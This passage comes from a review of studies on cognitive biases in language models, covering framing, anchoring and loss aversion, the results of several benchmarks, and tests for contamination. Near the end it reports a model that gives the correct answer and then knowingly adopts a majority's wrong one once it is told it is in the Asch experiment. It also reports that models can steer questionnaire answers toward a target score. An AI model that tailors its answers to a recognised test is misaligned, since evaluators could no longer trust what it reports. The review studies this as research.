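Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers, all in versions released in 2024. The average score was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. These averages appear to include a baseline program that picked options at random and scored about zero. Without it, the averages would be about 0.43, 0.41 and 0.35.

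The framing result is among the more convincing because its two prompts contain the same facts. In both, the model rates something described by a percentage. One prompt gives the percentage in positive terms and the other in negative terms, much as a 90% success rate can be restated as a 10% failure rate.

Information bias, which means wanting information that could not change the decision, had the highest average score, 0.54. In response to the control prompt, the model reports how confident it is about going ahead with a plan. In response to the treatment prompt, it reports whether it needs more information first. A model scores high if it reports both confidence and a need for more information. A sensible manager could easily give both answers, so this score may reflect ordinary caution.

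The loss-aversion test has a different flaw. It offers a sure gain of some amount a, or a gamble with an even chance of winning λ × a or losing a. According to the published description, λ only has to be greater than 2, which makes the gamble worth more on average. In fact, the gamble's average value is (λ − 1) × a ÷ 2, which exceeds a only when λ is greater than 3. If a is 100 and λ is 2.5, the gamble is worth 75 on average, so a model that takes the sure 100 has made the better choice by this measure, but the test counts its answer as loss aversion. Even when the gamble is worth more, a refusal might reflect aversion to risk in general rather than to losses in particular.

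Two biases had strongly negative averages. People with status-quo bias prefer whatever arrangement is already in place, but the models tended to prefer the alternative. The disposition effect is investors' habit of selling assets that have gained value and keeping those that have lost it, but the models tended to sell the one that had lost value. Neither reversal is clearly a mistake. The investment prompt, for example, describes only two assets and their recent price changes, which is too little to determine which one to sell.

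Averages across models also hide large differences. On anchoring, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.67 and WizardLM-2 7B scored −0.05. On the bandwagon effect, the tendency to side with the majority, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.80 and Mistral Small scored 0.01. A finding that language models in general show a bias may therefore not predict how a particular model behaves.

Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's overall bias and its size or general ability. They measured overall bias by averaging the absolute values of the scores, so that shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out. The 20 models scored between 0.32 and 0.41. However, this measure also counts inconsistency as bias. The random baseline scored highest, at 0.54, because random answers differ a lot between the two prompts even though they favour no direction.

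The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, tied for the lowest score at 0.32, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests. Its low score is therefore poor evidence of good judgment, as with the earliest models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study.

### A battery written by people

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested fewer biases on more models. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios by hand to test eight biases, including anchoring, availability and framing. A program produced 25 versions of each scenario by changing names, objects and numbers. The researchers presented every version at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with background facts and instructions on how to answer. This gave 27,500 prompts, which they put to 45 models. They ran 20 of the models at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly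 a model picks its words, and the other 25 at one, for a total of 2,887,500 responses.

Most of that total comes from repetition. Four of the eight biases are tested with only 20 scenarios each, and a flaw in any one of these scenarios recurs in 125 prompts for every model and temperature. The extra temperature settings added little, since temperature made a reliable difference for only one bias. The many responses give a precise estimate of how the models answer these 220 scenarios, but much weaker evidence of how they would answer others.

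The scoring is also different, with no control prompts and a program that classifies each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated to the question. In one example, the model must choose between a surgeon with an 11% death rate and another with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, so choosing the second counts as framing bias. Unlike many of the tests by Malberg and colleagues, this question has a right answer. But without a control prompt, nobody can tell whether a wrong answer comes from the framing or from poor arithmetic. A useful control would describe both surgeons by their success rates.

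The same problem affects the example for anchoring. In it, a statement that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstate highways last year is followed by a question about how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased, since the true figure is over 20 million. A model that lacked information about Florida's population might give such an answer without any anchor.

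The models' average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. For comparison, a model that picked a surgeon at random would give a biased answer half the time. In the example for interpretation bias, people start laughing as you enter a room, and the model says whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so random guessing would give a biased answer two-thirds of the time. The 57.3% may therefore come as much from a small model's confusion as from any human-like tendency. Unrelated answers count as resistance to bias, so they can improve a model's score.

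Knipper and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but they describe the effect in two incompatible ways. They write in the abstract that models with more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", but in the conclusion that such models can reduce it "by up to 39.5%". The figure equals the gap between the best and worst models, 57.3 − 17.8 = 39.5 percentage points. That gap can't be attributed to size alone, because the two models, o4-mini and Qwen2.5-0.5B, come from different companies and also differ in training.

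A comparison within one family of models is fairer. These are the results for Qwen2.5:

| Parameters (billions) | Biased answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3% |
| 1.5 | 54.4% |
| 3 | 40.5% |
| 7 | 38.9% |
| 14 | 33.7% |
| 32 | 30.6% |
| 72 | 30.6% |

Bias fell by about 27 points between the smallest model and the 32-billion-parameter one, then stopped falling. Across all the models, size accounted for about 20% of the variation in interpretation bias, 12% in framing and 2% in anchoring.

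### The same models in both batteries

If the two batteries measured a general tendency towards bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Eight models appear in both:

| Model | Average score without signs, Malberg and colleagues | Biased answers, Knipper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.37 | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.36 | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 38.7% |
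| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.33 | 40.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.32 | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.32 | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.32 | 54.7% |

Llama 3.1 70B looks the most biased of the eight models in the first battery and the least biased in the second. Llama 3.2 1B ties for the best score in the first and has the worst in the second. The results show no sign that the two batteries agree, though eight models are too few to establish a pattern and the scores in the first battery are close together.

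The scoring probably explains part of this. A model that ignores the details and picks the same option every time shows no shift between control and treatment prompts, so it looks unbiased on most of the tests by Malberg and colleagues. Knipper and colleagues count the same habit as bias whenever the repeated choice is the biased option. Many of their questions also have right answers, which gives capable models an advantage. The batteries also cover different biases, and a model can resist one but show another. Someone choosing a model would learn more from its results on the one or two biases that matter for the job than from its overall rank in either battery.

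*CogBias* (2026) keeps the paired prompts but uses only tasks whose correct answer a program can calculate. A researcher can then see whether the trigger made the answer worse as well as whether it changed the answer. This rule excludes questions like the disease problem, which have no single right answer.

### Repeating the tests in other conditions

Other researchers can easily rerun a fixed set of prompts. *Shachi* (2025), which describes a system for simulating groups of AI agents, includes a rerun of Malberg and colleagues' tests. The new scores differed from the published ones by only 0.04 on average. This is good evidence that the procedure is repeatable, though a flawed template would give the same misleading score each time.

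Scores were less stable in another experiment, where agents running on GPT-4o mini took the tests while keeping their memories of earlier simulations. Agents that had spent time on a simulated social network showed more in-group bias (favouring members of their own group) and a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Those that had worked and traded in a simulated economy put more value on things they already owned but showed less loss aversion. The original tests always start a fresh conversation, which prevents earlier context from affecting the comparison but leaves out the long histories that many AI agents now work with. Adding detail to the prompt also changed results, cutting biased answers on the availability questions in Knipper and colleagues' battery by up to 15 percentage points.

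Neither battery can show why a model's answer changed, because the score records only the option the model chose. A model that chooses a higher budget after reading the number 87 might be treating the number as a hint, copying a nearby figure, or adjusting too little from a starting point.

Publishing a battery also lets people train models on it. Malberg and colleagues ask people not to do this with their tests, but they gave special permission to one project, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which used them to train models to be less biased. If a model trained this way scored well on the same 30,000 tests, it could be because the model had become familiar with the templates. Only new tests could show whether its judgment had improved.

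## Comparisons with people and with more capable models

The batteries do not establish whether a model's shift matches the one people show, or whether it fades as models improve. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined both issues by putting sixteen questions from the psychology literature to twelve models from four companies. The large, advanced models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B served as their smaller versions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 2 70B as their predecessors.

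Each answer falls into one of three groups. A rational answer follows the laws of probability and expected utility theory, the standard economic account in which a person weighs the value of each final outcome by its probability. A human-like answer is the mistake most people made in the original experiment. Any remaining answer counts as "other", so that a model's unrelated mistakes are not counted as human-like.

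### Preferences and beliefs

Six of the questions concern preferences (what to choose) and ten concern beliefs (what is true or likely). One preference question comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work. In the first version, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both versions leave you with either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, even though both versions were in the same prompt. Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both versions.

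To test models' beliefs, Bini and colleagues showed each model a chart of 40 past values of a series and asked it to predict the next ones. Each value equals ρ times the previous value plus a random shock. If ρ is 0, the latest value carries no information about the next, and if ρ is 1, the latest value is the best forecast. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, especially when it is low. The ρ implied by the forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was close to the true value, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if ρ were too high, as people do.

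On the other questions too, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two, Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. The rise in human-like preferences with size alone was not statistically significant.

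The preference half of this finding is weaker. A model usually gave the same answer in nearly all of its 100 runs, so the six questions provide little more than six observations per model. The label "rational" is also narrow, since taking the gamble in both versions of the money question is consistent but counts as "other". The size comparison is doubtful for OpenAI's models because GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 and scores higher on the general-knowledge test that Bini and colleagues list.

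The three large models' beliefs were rational only in some conditions. When the models had to forecast five steps ahead instead of one, they overestimated ρ, as people do. They also became more biased in one-step forecasts when the prompt explained what kind of process generated the series. That explanation made no difference to people in the original experiment.

### Models beside human participants

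Bini and colleagues took the human answer from earlier publications. Other researchers have compared models with data from individual participants and found some differences that would not show up in a search for human biases alone. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave moral dilemmas to models and to people. The models had a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing even when acting would bring the better result. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", but people did not. These models' advice could therefore flip when the question changed from whether to act to whether to refrain.

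Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, studied base rates, meaning how common something is before considering evidence about a particular case. In their scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the chance that each was the doctor, then estimated again after being told that one of them had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Each model completed the task 420 times, and the human data came from 294 participants in a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues.

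These estimates allow a check against Bayes' rule, which gives the correct new probability that the person who operated is the doctor:

new probability = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × n)

Here p is the earlier estimate that this person is the doctor, d is the share of doctors who perform surgery, and n is the share of nurses who do. Both models came close to the correct value, as people did. However, the models put n at exactly 0 in at least 99% of trials. The formula then gives 100% for any p above 0, so the base rate doesn't affect the result and the task can't show whether the models would have used it properly.

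Question order affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers more strongly than people's. When the model first estimated how many nurses perform surgery, it then gave a probability of 100% in all 210 sessions. When it estimated the probability first, its median answer was 95%, which is inconsistent with its later answer that no nurses perform surgery.

People in the 2019 study judged the man more likely to be the doctor, yet they thought badly of the competence and morals of someone else who gave that answer. Vitali and Banaji found the same combination in both models, in a stronger form. It is debatable whether this is an error, because one can accept a statistic and still object to a person who volunteers it. But the similarity between models and people is striking, since nothing in the arithmetic would produce it.

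A model can also match people on one form of a question and not on another. Many people trust a computer's prediction less than a person's even when the computer is more accurate, a bias called algorithm aversion. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested eight models in mid-2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, and the small and large versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The models rated their trust in algorithms and in human experts from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, and all eight rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. Five models favoured the human on every task, while people in the original study did so on 77% of tasks.

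Bo and colleagues then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, with the human and the algorithm each being the better one in half the trials. The models now favoured the algorithm, choosing it 69.9% of the time for predicting students' performance and 52.8% of the time for diagnosing heart disease, where they chose the human 34.6% of the time. The bets differ from the ratings in what the model knows as well as in what it has to do, so the format may not fully explain the change. Still, a study that used only one of these tests would miss that the human bias in the ratings reversed in the bets.

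Predicting a person's biased choice is a different ability from making a biased choice oneself. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 1,648 people made decisions in conversation with a chatbot. Three of the six problems tested framing, for example by giving the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. The other three tested status-quo bias by presenting one option as the existing arrangement. Before the decision, some participants answered easy yes-or-no questions, while others had to keep track of a chain of comparisons, such as a third artist who performs as often as the second and earns half as much as the first.

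Participants showed both biases. The harder conversation demanded more mental effort and made the biases stronger on some problems. The researchers then asked GPT-4 models, GPT-5 and several open models to predict each participant's choice from that person's background and conversation. Accuracy varied between problems, but the predictions reproduced both biases and the effect of the harder conversation. The GPT-4 models did this better than GPT-5 or the open models.

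Pilli and Nallur's result is therefore evidence that models contain usable knowledge of human biases. A model could use that knowledge to predict a framing effect in a person's choices while its own choices stay consistent across framings. The result also shows that a newer model does not always imitate people better, even when asked to.

### More reasoning, no less bias

Many psychologists attribute anchoring and framing to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower thinking can correct. If a reasoning model's written reasoning works like slow thinking, more of it should reduce these biases. Kraishan tested this with 30 items from the battery by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. The seven models formed four comparisons: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its thinking mode, GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off, DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking version of Qwen3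 against the ordinary one.

The experiment took 12,350 calls, with ten runs of every prompt in each condition. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words) of reasoning, and recorded how many the models actually used. These are the averages:

| Model | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
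| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Cannot switch off | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3, thinking version | Cannot switch off | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The requested token limit had little effect on how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used the same small number of reasoning tokens at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Comparing results by requested limit would have meant comparing conditions that barely differed, so Kraishan related bias to the number of tokens actually used.

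Reasoning did not reduce the size of the shifts in any of the four comparisons. On average, the shifts were larger with reasoning by 0.031 of the answer scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. A typical shift covered about a quarter of the scale or more, so any reduction on these items is probably small by comparison. The shifts also did not reliably shrink in any model as it used more tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 provide the best evidence because reasoning was switched on and off within the same model, whereas the models in the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs also differ in training. These results don't cover very long reasoning, since the longest averages for a single item were about 3,400 tokens.

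### Has framing reversed?

Kraishan also reports that five of the six biases went in the opposite direction from the human bias on average, and that the reversal was statistically reliable for framing. This conflicts with Malberg and colleagues, who used items from the same pool and found framing and loss aversion in the human direction. The table shows Kraishan's average scores next to the change that each test treats as human-like. A positive score is supposed to mean a human-like bias.

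| Bias | Human-like change from control to treatment | Kraishan's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The estimate moves towards the anchor | +0.163 |
| Availability | An outcome seems likelier after a recent example | −0.035 |
| Escalation of commitment | The model is readier to change a decision when someone else made it | −0.070 |
| Confirmation bias | Fewer opposing arguments seem relevant once the model has decided | −0.139 |
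| Framing | The rating falls when the wording turns negative | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | The model keeps to the sure option when the two options swap places | −0.586 |

A difference between the two formulas could produce this pattern without any change in the models. The common form of the score in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* is control minus treatment, whereas Kraishan uses treatment minus control. Both multiply the result by the benchmark's direction factor, k. Suppose a model follows the human pattern and gives a rating of 6 under positive wording and 4 under negative wording. With k = 1, the original score is (6 − 4) ÷ 6 = 0.33. Kraishan's formula divides by the length of the scale, which is also 6 here, and gives (4 − 6) ÷ 6 = −0.33.

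The same thing happens for any bias that uses the common form, whatever the value of k, because swapping the order of subtraction changes the sign. Kraishan states that k is applied as the benchmark specifies and that positive scores mean human-like shifts, but with the published formulas, these statements can't both be true for these biases. Either Kraishan adjusted k in a way the paper does not describe, or human-like shifts produced negative scores.

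Anchoring could avoid the problem. The longer form of the original score can measure how far each answer lies from the anchor, which changes the meaning of k. Kraishan's formula leaves out the anchor, so unless k varies with the anchor's position, the formula gives a positive score whenever the estimate rises. A rise is human-like only if the anchor is higher than the estimate would have been without it. The one bias that kept its sign may therefore have done so because of how the score is calculated.

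Kraishan offers other explanations for the conflict. The seven models are newer than the 20 that Malberg and colleagues tested, each bias has only five items, and the scores average ten varied runs instead of using one run with the randomness turned down. Averaging should make a result steadier, but it shouldn't reverse it. Five items could be unrepresentative, but the framing items agreed closely with one another. Kraishan's prompts also required a final line with an option number, while the original study used a second request to extract the choice, but it is hard to see how this small difference would make models prefer the negative description.

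The order of subtraction is the most likely explanation for the framing result. A change in rating from 5 to 3 would score 0.40 in the original study, close to its reported average of 0.41, and −0.33 under Kraishan's formula with the same k, close to the reported −0.336. New training could in principle have reversed the framing effect, but models that had learned to ignore wording would score near zero, and these models' ratings shifted by about two steps on a seven-point scale. The average ratings under the positive and negative wording would show which explanation is correct.

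Loss aversion is less clear because a real reversal is plausible there. The gamble in that test is often worth more on average than the sure gain, and Kraishan suggests that recent models may choose the higher average. The ordinary version of Qwen3 scored −0.87. A shift that large means it kept choosing the same option nearly every time the two swapped places, but we can't tell from the score alone whether that option was the gamble or the sure gain.

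The finding about reasoning holds even if most of the signs are wrong, because it depends only on the size of the shifts. Kraishan also reports a smaller result, that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 drifted further from the human direction as they reasoned more. If most of the signs are wrong, they drifted slightly towards it instead.

### Do reasoning models anchor less?

By contrast, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, by Huang and colleagues, reports the least anchoring in reasoning models. It gives the share of 100 questions on which each of eleven models showed clear anchoring. The two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were at 22% and 25%. GPT-4o followed at 27.3%, GPT-4o mini was at 37%, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was at 60.5%. The other six, from the Llama, Phi, Qwen, Mistral and Falcon families, were between 34.7% and 57.1%.

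This is weak evidence that reasoning was the cause. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o amounts to about two questions, and the study didn't test either reasoning model with its reasoning turned off. Qwen3 also answered some questions only 30 times per condition instead of 100, which made a significant shift harder to detect.

Two other studies of anchoring disagree in the same way. Takenami and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations. Lou and Sun (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to ignore the anchor.

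The studies probably disagree partly because they used different kinds of questions. Huang and colleagues mostly asked for facts, such as the number of fjords in Norway, and a model that reasons can recall related facts and check its guess. To test anchoring, Kraishan asked for values such as a budget share, where there is no fact to recover and extra reasoning has little to check a guess against. A model that already knows the answer can also avoid anchoring without reasoning. In the study by Bini and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to the old United Nations question, possibly just because it knew the percentage.

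### Prompts meant to reduce bias

Since a change of wording can produce a bias, another change might remove it. Prompts meant to do this have had modest effects so far, and several that looked sensible made the answers worse. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. Telling the models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions.

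On three questions about risk, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not improve the answers. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by about 29% and increased human-like ones by about 20%, possibly because describing the mistakes encouraged them.

Huang and colleagues tried several prompts on two small models. The figures are the shares of questions with clear anchoring:

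| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Think carefully about the question | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Background knowledge supplied | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| A second turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Set a standard first, then answer | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Only the last prompt helped noticeably, and only on Llama. Kraishan tried an even simpler instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but the average reduction, 0.015 on a score of about 0.16, was not statistically significant.

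Jhang borrowed another idea from research on people, that the average of several guesses is often better than a single guess. Jhang asked models for five estimates with a weight for each, and took the weighted average. The main experiment, from October and November 2026, covers the most recent models in any of these comparisons: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort, along with the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. Jhang registered 45 tests in advance, some of the biases and some of the effect of asking for five estimates. Eleven confirmed a difference in one direction or the other.

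Only one of those effects was reliably larger than the minimum Jhang had set for an effect worth attention, and it was harmful. The prompt told gpt-oss-120b that something had happened and then asked how likely it was. Its answers were 10.7 points further below 100% when it gave five estimates. When the right answer is at the top of the scale, spreading out the guesses can only lower the average. Yet Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved by 4.2 points on the same task, so the effect depends on the model. The effect on anchoring also varied by model. When the anchors were described as random numbers, giving five estimates cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

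A follow-up experiment helps to explain the harm by showing that asking for weights altered the models' answers. The request raised their errors by 2 to 4 percentage points on three measures, while using the weights in the average, instead of counting all the estimates equally, changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. In a small pilot on four probability problems told as stories, GPT-4o mini's average error rose from 10.9 points with one estimate to 19.3 with five, but fell to 7.3 when it committed to a single estimate before listing the others.

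### Newer models and the overall pattern

Jhang's experiment also measured the biases themselves in recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved towards anchors described as random. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer so many of the factual questions that Jhang dropped the registered anchoring tests for both models. Direct answers to base-rate problems were almost exactly right when the figures were set out plainly. Models showed no confirmed preference for options given explicitly random status-quo or default labels, but advice from an informed adviser moved their answers substantially.

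Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Jhang told the models an outcome, asked them to set it aside, and had them predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a lower probability than when they had not known it. The instruction to set the outcome aside may have made the models overcorrect somewhat, since Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates rose by 3.9 points without it.

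The Linda problem tests the rule that two things together can't be likelier than one of them alone. Imannezhad and colleagues (2026) directly compared language models with people on this rule. According to figures cited by Jhang, 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke it, compared with 58.5% of people's. In Jhang's own test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high-effort setting rated the combination below its less likely part on average, as the rule requires.

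In the table below, "disputed" means that good studies disagree or that the result depends on how the question is put.

| Bias | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Human direction | Found by Malberg and colleagues and Huang and colleagues; very small in two recent models tested by Jhang |
| Ambiguity aversion (avoiding unknown odds) | Human direction | All four large models tested by Bini and colleagues |
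| Omission bias | Human direction, stronger than in people | Cheung, Maier and Lieder |
| Condemning others for one's own statistical judgment | Human direction, stronger than in people | Vitali and Banaji |
| Base-rate neglect | Absent when the figures are set out plainly | Recent models tested by Jhang |
| Linda problem error | Absent on average in two recent models | Jhang; GPT-5 still made it sometimes |
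| Disposition effect | Reversed | Malberg and colleagues |
| Framing | Disputed, probably human direction | Human direction in Malberg and colleagues; reversed in Kraishan, perhaps because of the formula |
| Loss aversion | Disputed | The same conflict, with a real reversal more plausible |
| Availability, confirmation bias, escalation of commitment | Disputed | Weak or negative scores in Kraishan, with the same doubt about the formula |
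| Hindsight bias | Disputed | Human direction in Malberg and colleagues; reversed in recent models tested by Jhang |
| Status-quo bias | Disputed | Reversed in Malberg and colleagues; no confirmed effect in Jhang |
| Algorithm aversion | Disputed | Human direction in ratings and reversed in bets, both from Bo and colleagues |

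## Does the model recognise the experiment or react to the wording?

Most of these verdicts are based on a difference between a model's answers to a control prompt and a treatment prompt. Two things other than bias could cause that difference. A model trained on descriptions of the experiment may reproduce the answer that people famously gave. Or the model's answers may change whenever the prompt does, in which case an unrelated edit of the same size would also have changed them. These explanations need separate controls, because replacing a famous scenario with a new one addresses only memory, and averaging over many wordings of the famous scenario addresses only sensitivity to wording.

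### What models know about psychological tests

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) checked 21 models for knowledge of four questionnaires on personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism. Like tests of bias, these questionnaires are short, old and widely copied online.

The models first had to write out each item from only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. On average, their versions scored 0.31 for similarity to the real items, where 1 means the same meaning. A short definition of the trait behind each item scores 0.32, so the average model did no better than someone who knew roughly what the questionnaire was about. GPT-5 scored 0.56. When a keyword was removed from each item, GPT-5 supplied it in 79% of cases, compared with an average of 39% across the models.

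Nearly all the models could match questionnaire items to personality traits, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. Han and colleagues count this as contamination, but it is weak evidence that the models had seen the questionnaire, because a person who has never seen it could tell that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" concerns extraversion.

The last task is the most relevant to bias tests. The researchers gave each model an item and a target score and asked for the response that would produce that score. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. A capable model can therefore steer its answers toward a result it is given. The experiment doesn't show that models do this without being asked.

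Researchers who cannot see the training data need some other way to detect contamination. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *Assessing Contamination in Large Language Models*, look at how well a model predicts the question itself. A model may be sure of an answer because it worked it out, but it is unlikely to predict the exact words of a question it has never seen. Their method, LogProber, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to successive fragments of the question, and fits this curve to the running total:

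f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

Here x is the position in the question, A is the depth at which the curve levels off, and B is how quickly it gets there. If the model has memorised a question, it soon predicts the remaining words well, so A is small and B is large.

One test of LogProber used seven items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball, and many people say the ball costs 10p when it costs 5p. A new version of this question asks about a scarf and a hat. LogProber completely separated the old items from the new ones, with an average log(A) of −1.04 for the old and 1.28 for the new.

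Yax and colleagues then trained an early Llama model on the new items. LogProber detected the contamination when the model learned to predict both questions and answers. It missed the contamination when the model learned to predict only the answers, because the model memorised them perfectly but its predictions of the questions showed no sign of this. Developers often train models to predict only the answers during instruction tuning, so a clean result from LogProber can't rule out contamination.

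### Naming the experiment

PsyAgentBench, a benchmark released in August 2026, tests whether knowledge of an experiment changes what a model does. It varies two features of the prompt independently. The prompt either presents the task as routine work or names the experiment, for example by telling the model that it is a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. The content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. The benchmark also gives the model an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none.

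In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, participants judged which of three lines matched a reference line after several actors all gave the same obviously wrong answer. People went along with the actors in roughly 37% of such trials. In the version for models, scripted agents give the wrong answer in a shared transcript, and the invented content uses strings of symbols instead of lines. The other main experiments cover anchoring, framing, favouritism between groups, and sunk costs, where people continue with a failing project because they have already spent money on it.

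The whole dataset contains 41,904 trials. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with no personality in the prompt:

| Effect | People | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
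| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conformity figure is the share of trials in which the model adopted the majority's wrong answer. The anchoring figure is Jacowitz and Kahneman's index. The framing figure is the share of answers that choose the certain option when the prompt describes gains, minus the share that choose it when the prompt describes losses. The sunk-cost figure is how much the share of answers that continue the project rises when the prompt mentions earlier spending.

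Conformity rose from 0% to 83.3% when the prompt named the textbook experiment. The model had not misjudged the lines; in some responses it gave the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway. It also conformed more than twice as often as people do, so it was not reproducing the published rate. Naming the experiment in a test would have made the model appear to have an exaggerated human bias, although it never conformed when the experiment was not named.

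Neither of the two Llama models in the conformity experiment reacted to the name alone. When given both the name and an agreeable personality, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of invented ones, as one would expect if it was recalling Asch's experiment. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120b conformed in 96.7% of textbook trials and 85.8% of invented ones, so its behaviour depended much less on the familiar material. The invented task was harder for the Llama models, which makes the comparison between models less exact.

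The framing effect also appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. When it did, gpt-oss-120b chose the certain option in the textbook disease problem 99.4% of the time when outcomes were described as gains and 37.5% when they were described as losses. The effect was larger in an invented scenario about a logistics failure, so the model can't just have been repeating the published percentages for the disease problem. It could still have learned the general rule that people in framing experiments avoid risk under gains and seek it under losses. The difference between the textbook and invented content is uncertain because each had only one scenario.

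Without the name, the model took the certain option nearly every time under both wordings. A preference that strong could hide a weaker framing effect, which might have shown up if the gamble had been more attractive. Other models show framing effects without any such hint, as in Malberg and colleagues' battery. PsyAgentBench therefore shows that recognition can produce a framing effect, but not that it produced the ones in earlier studies.

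### Is the name a hint or an order?

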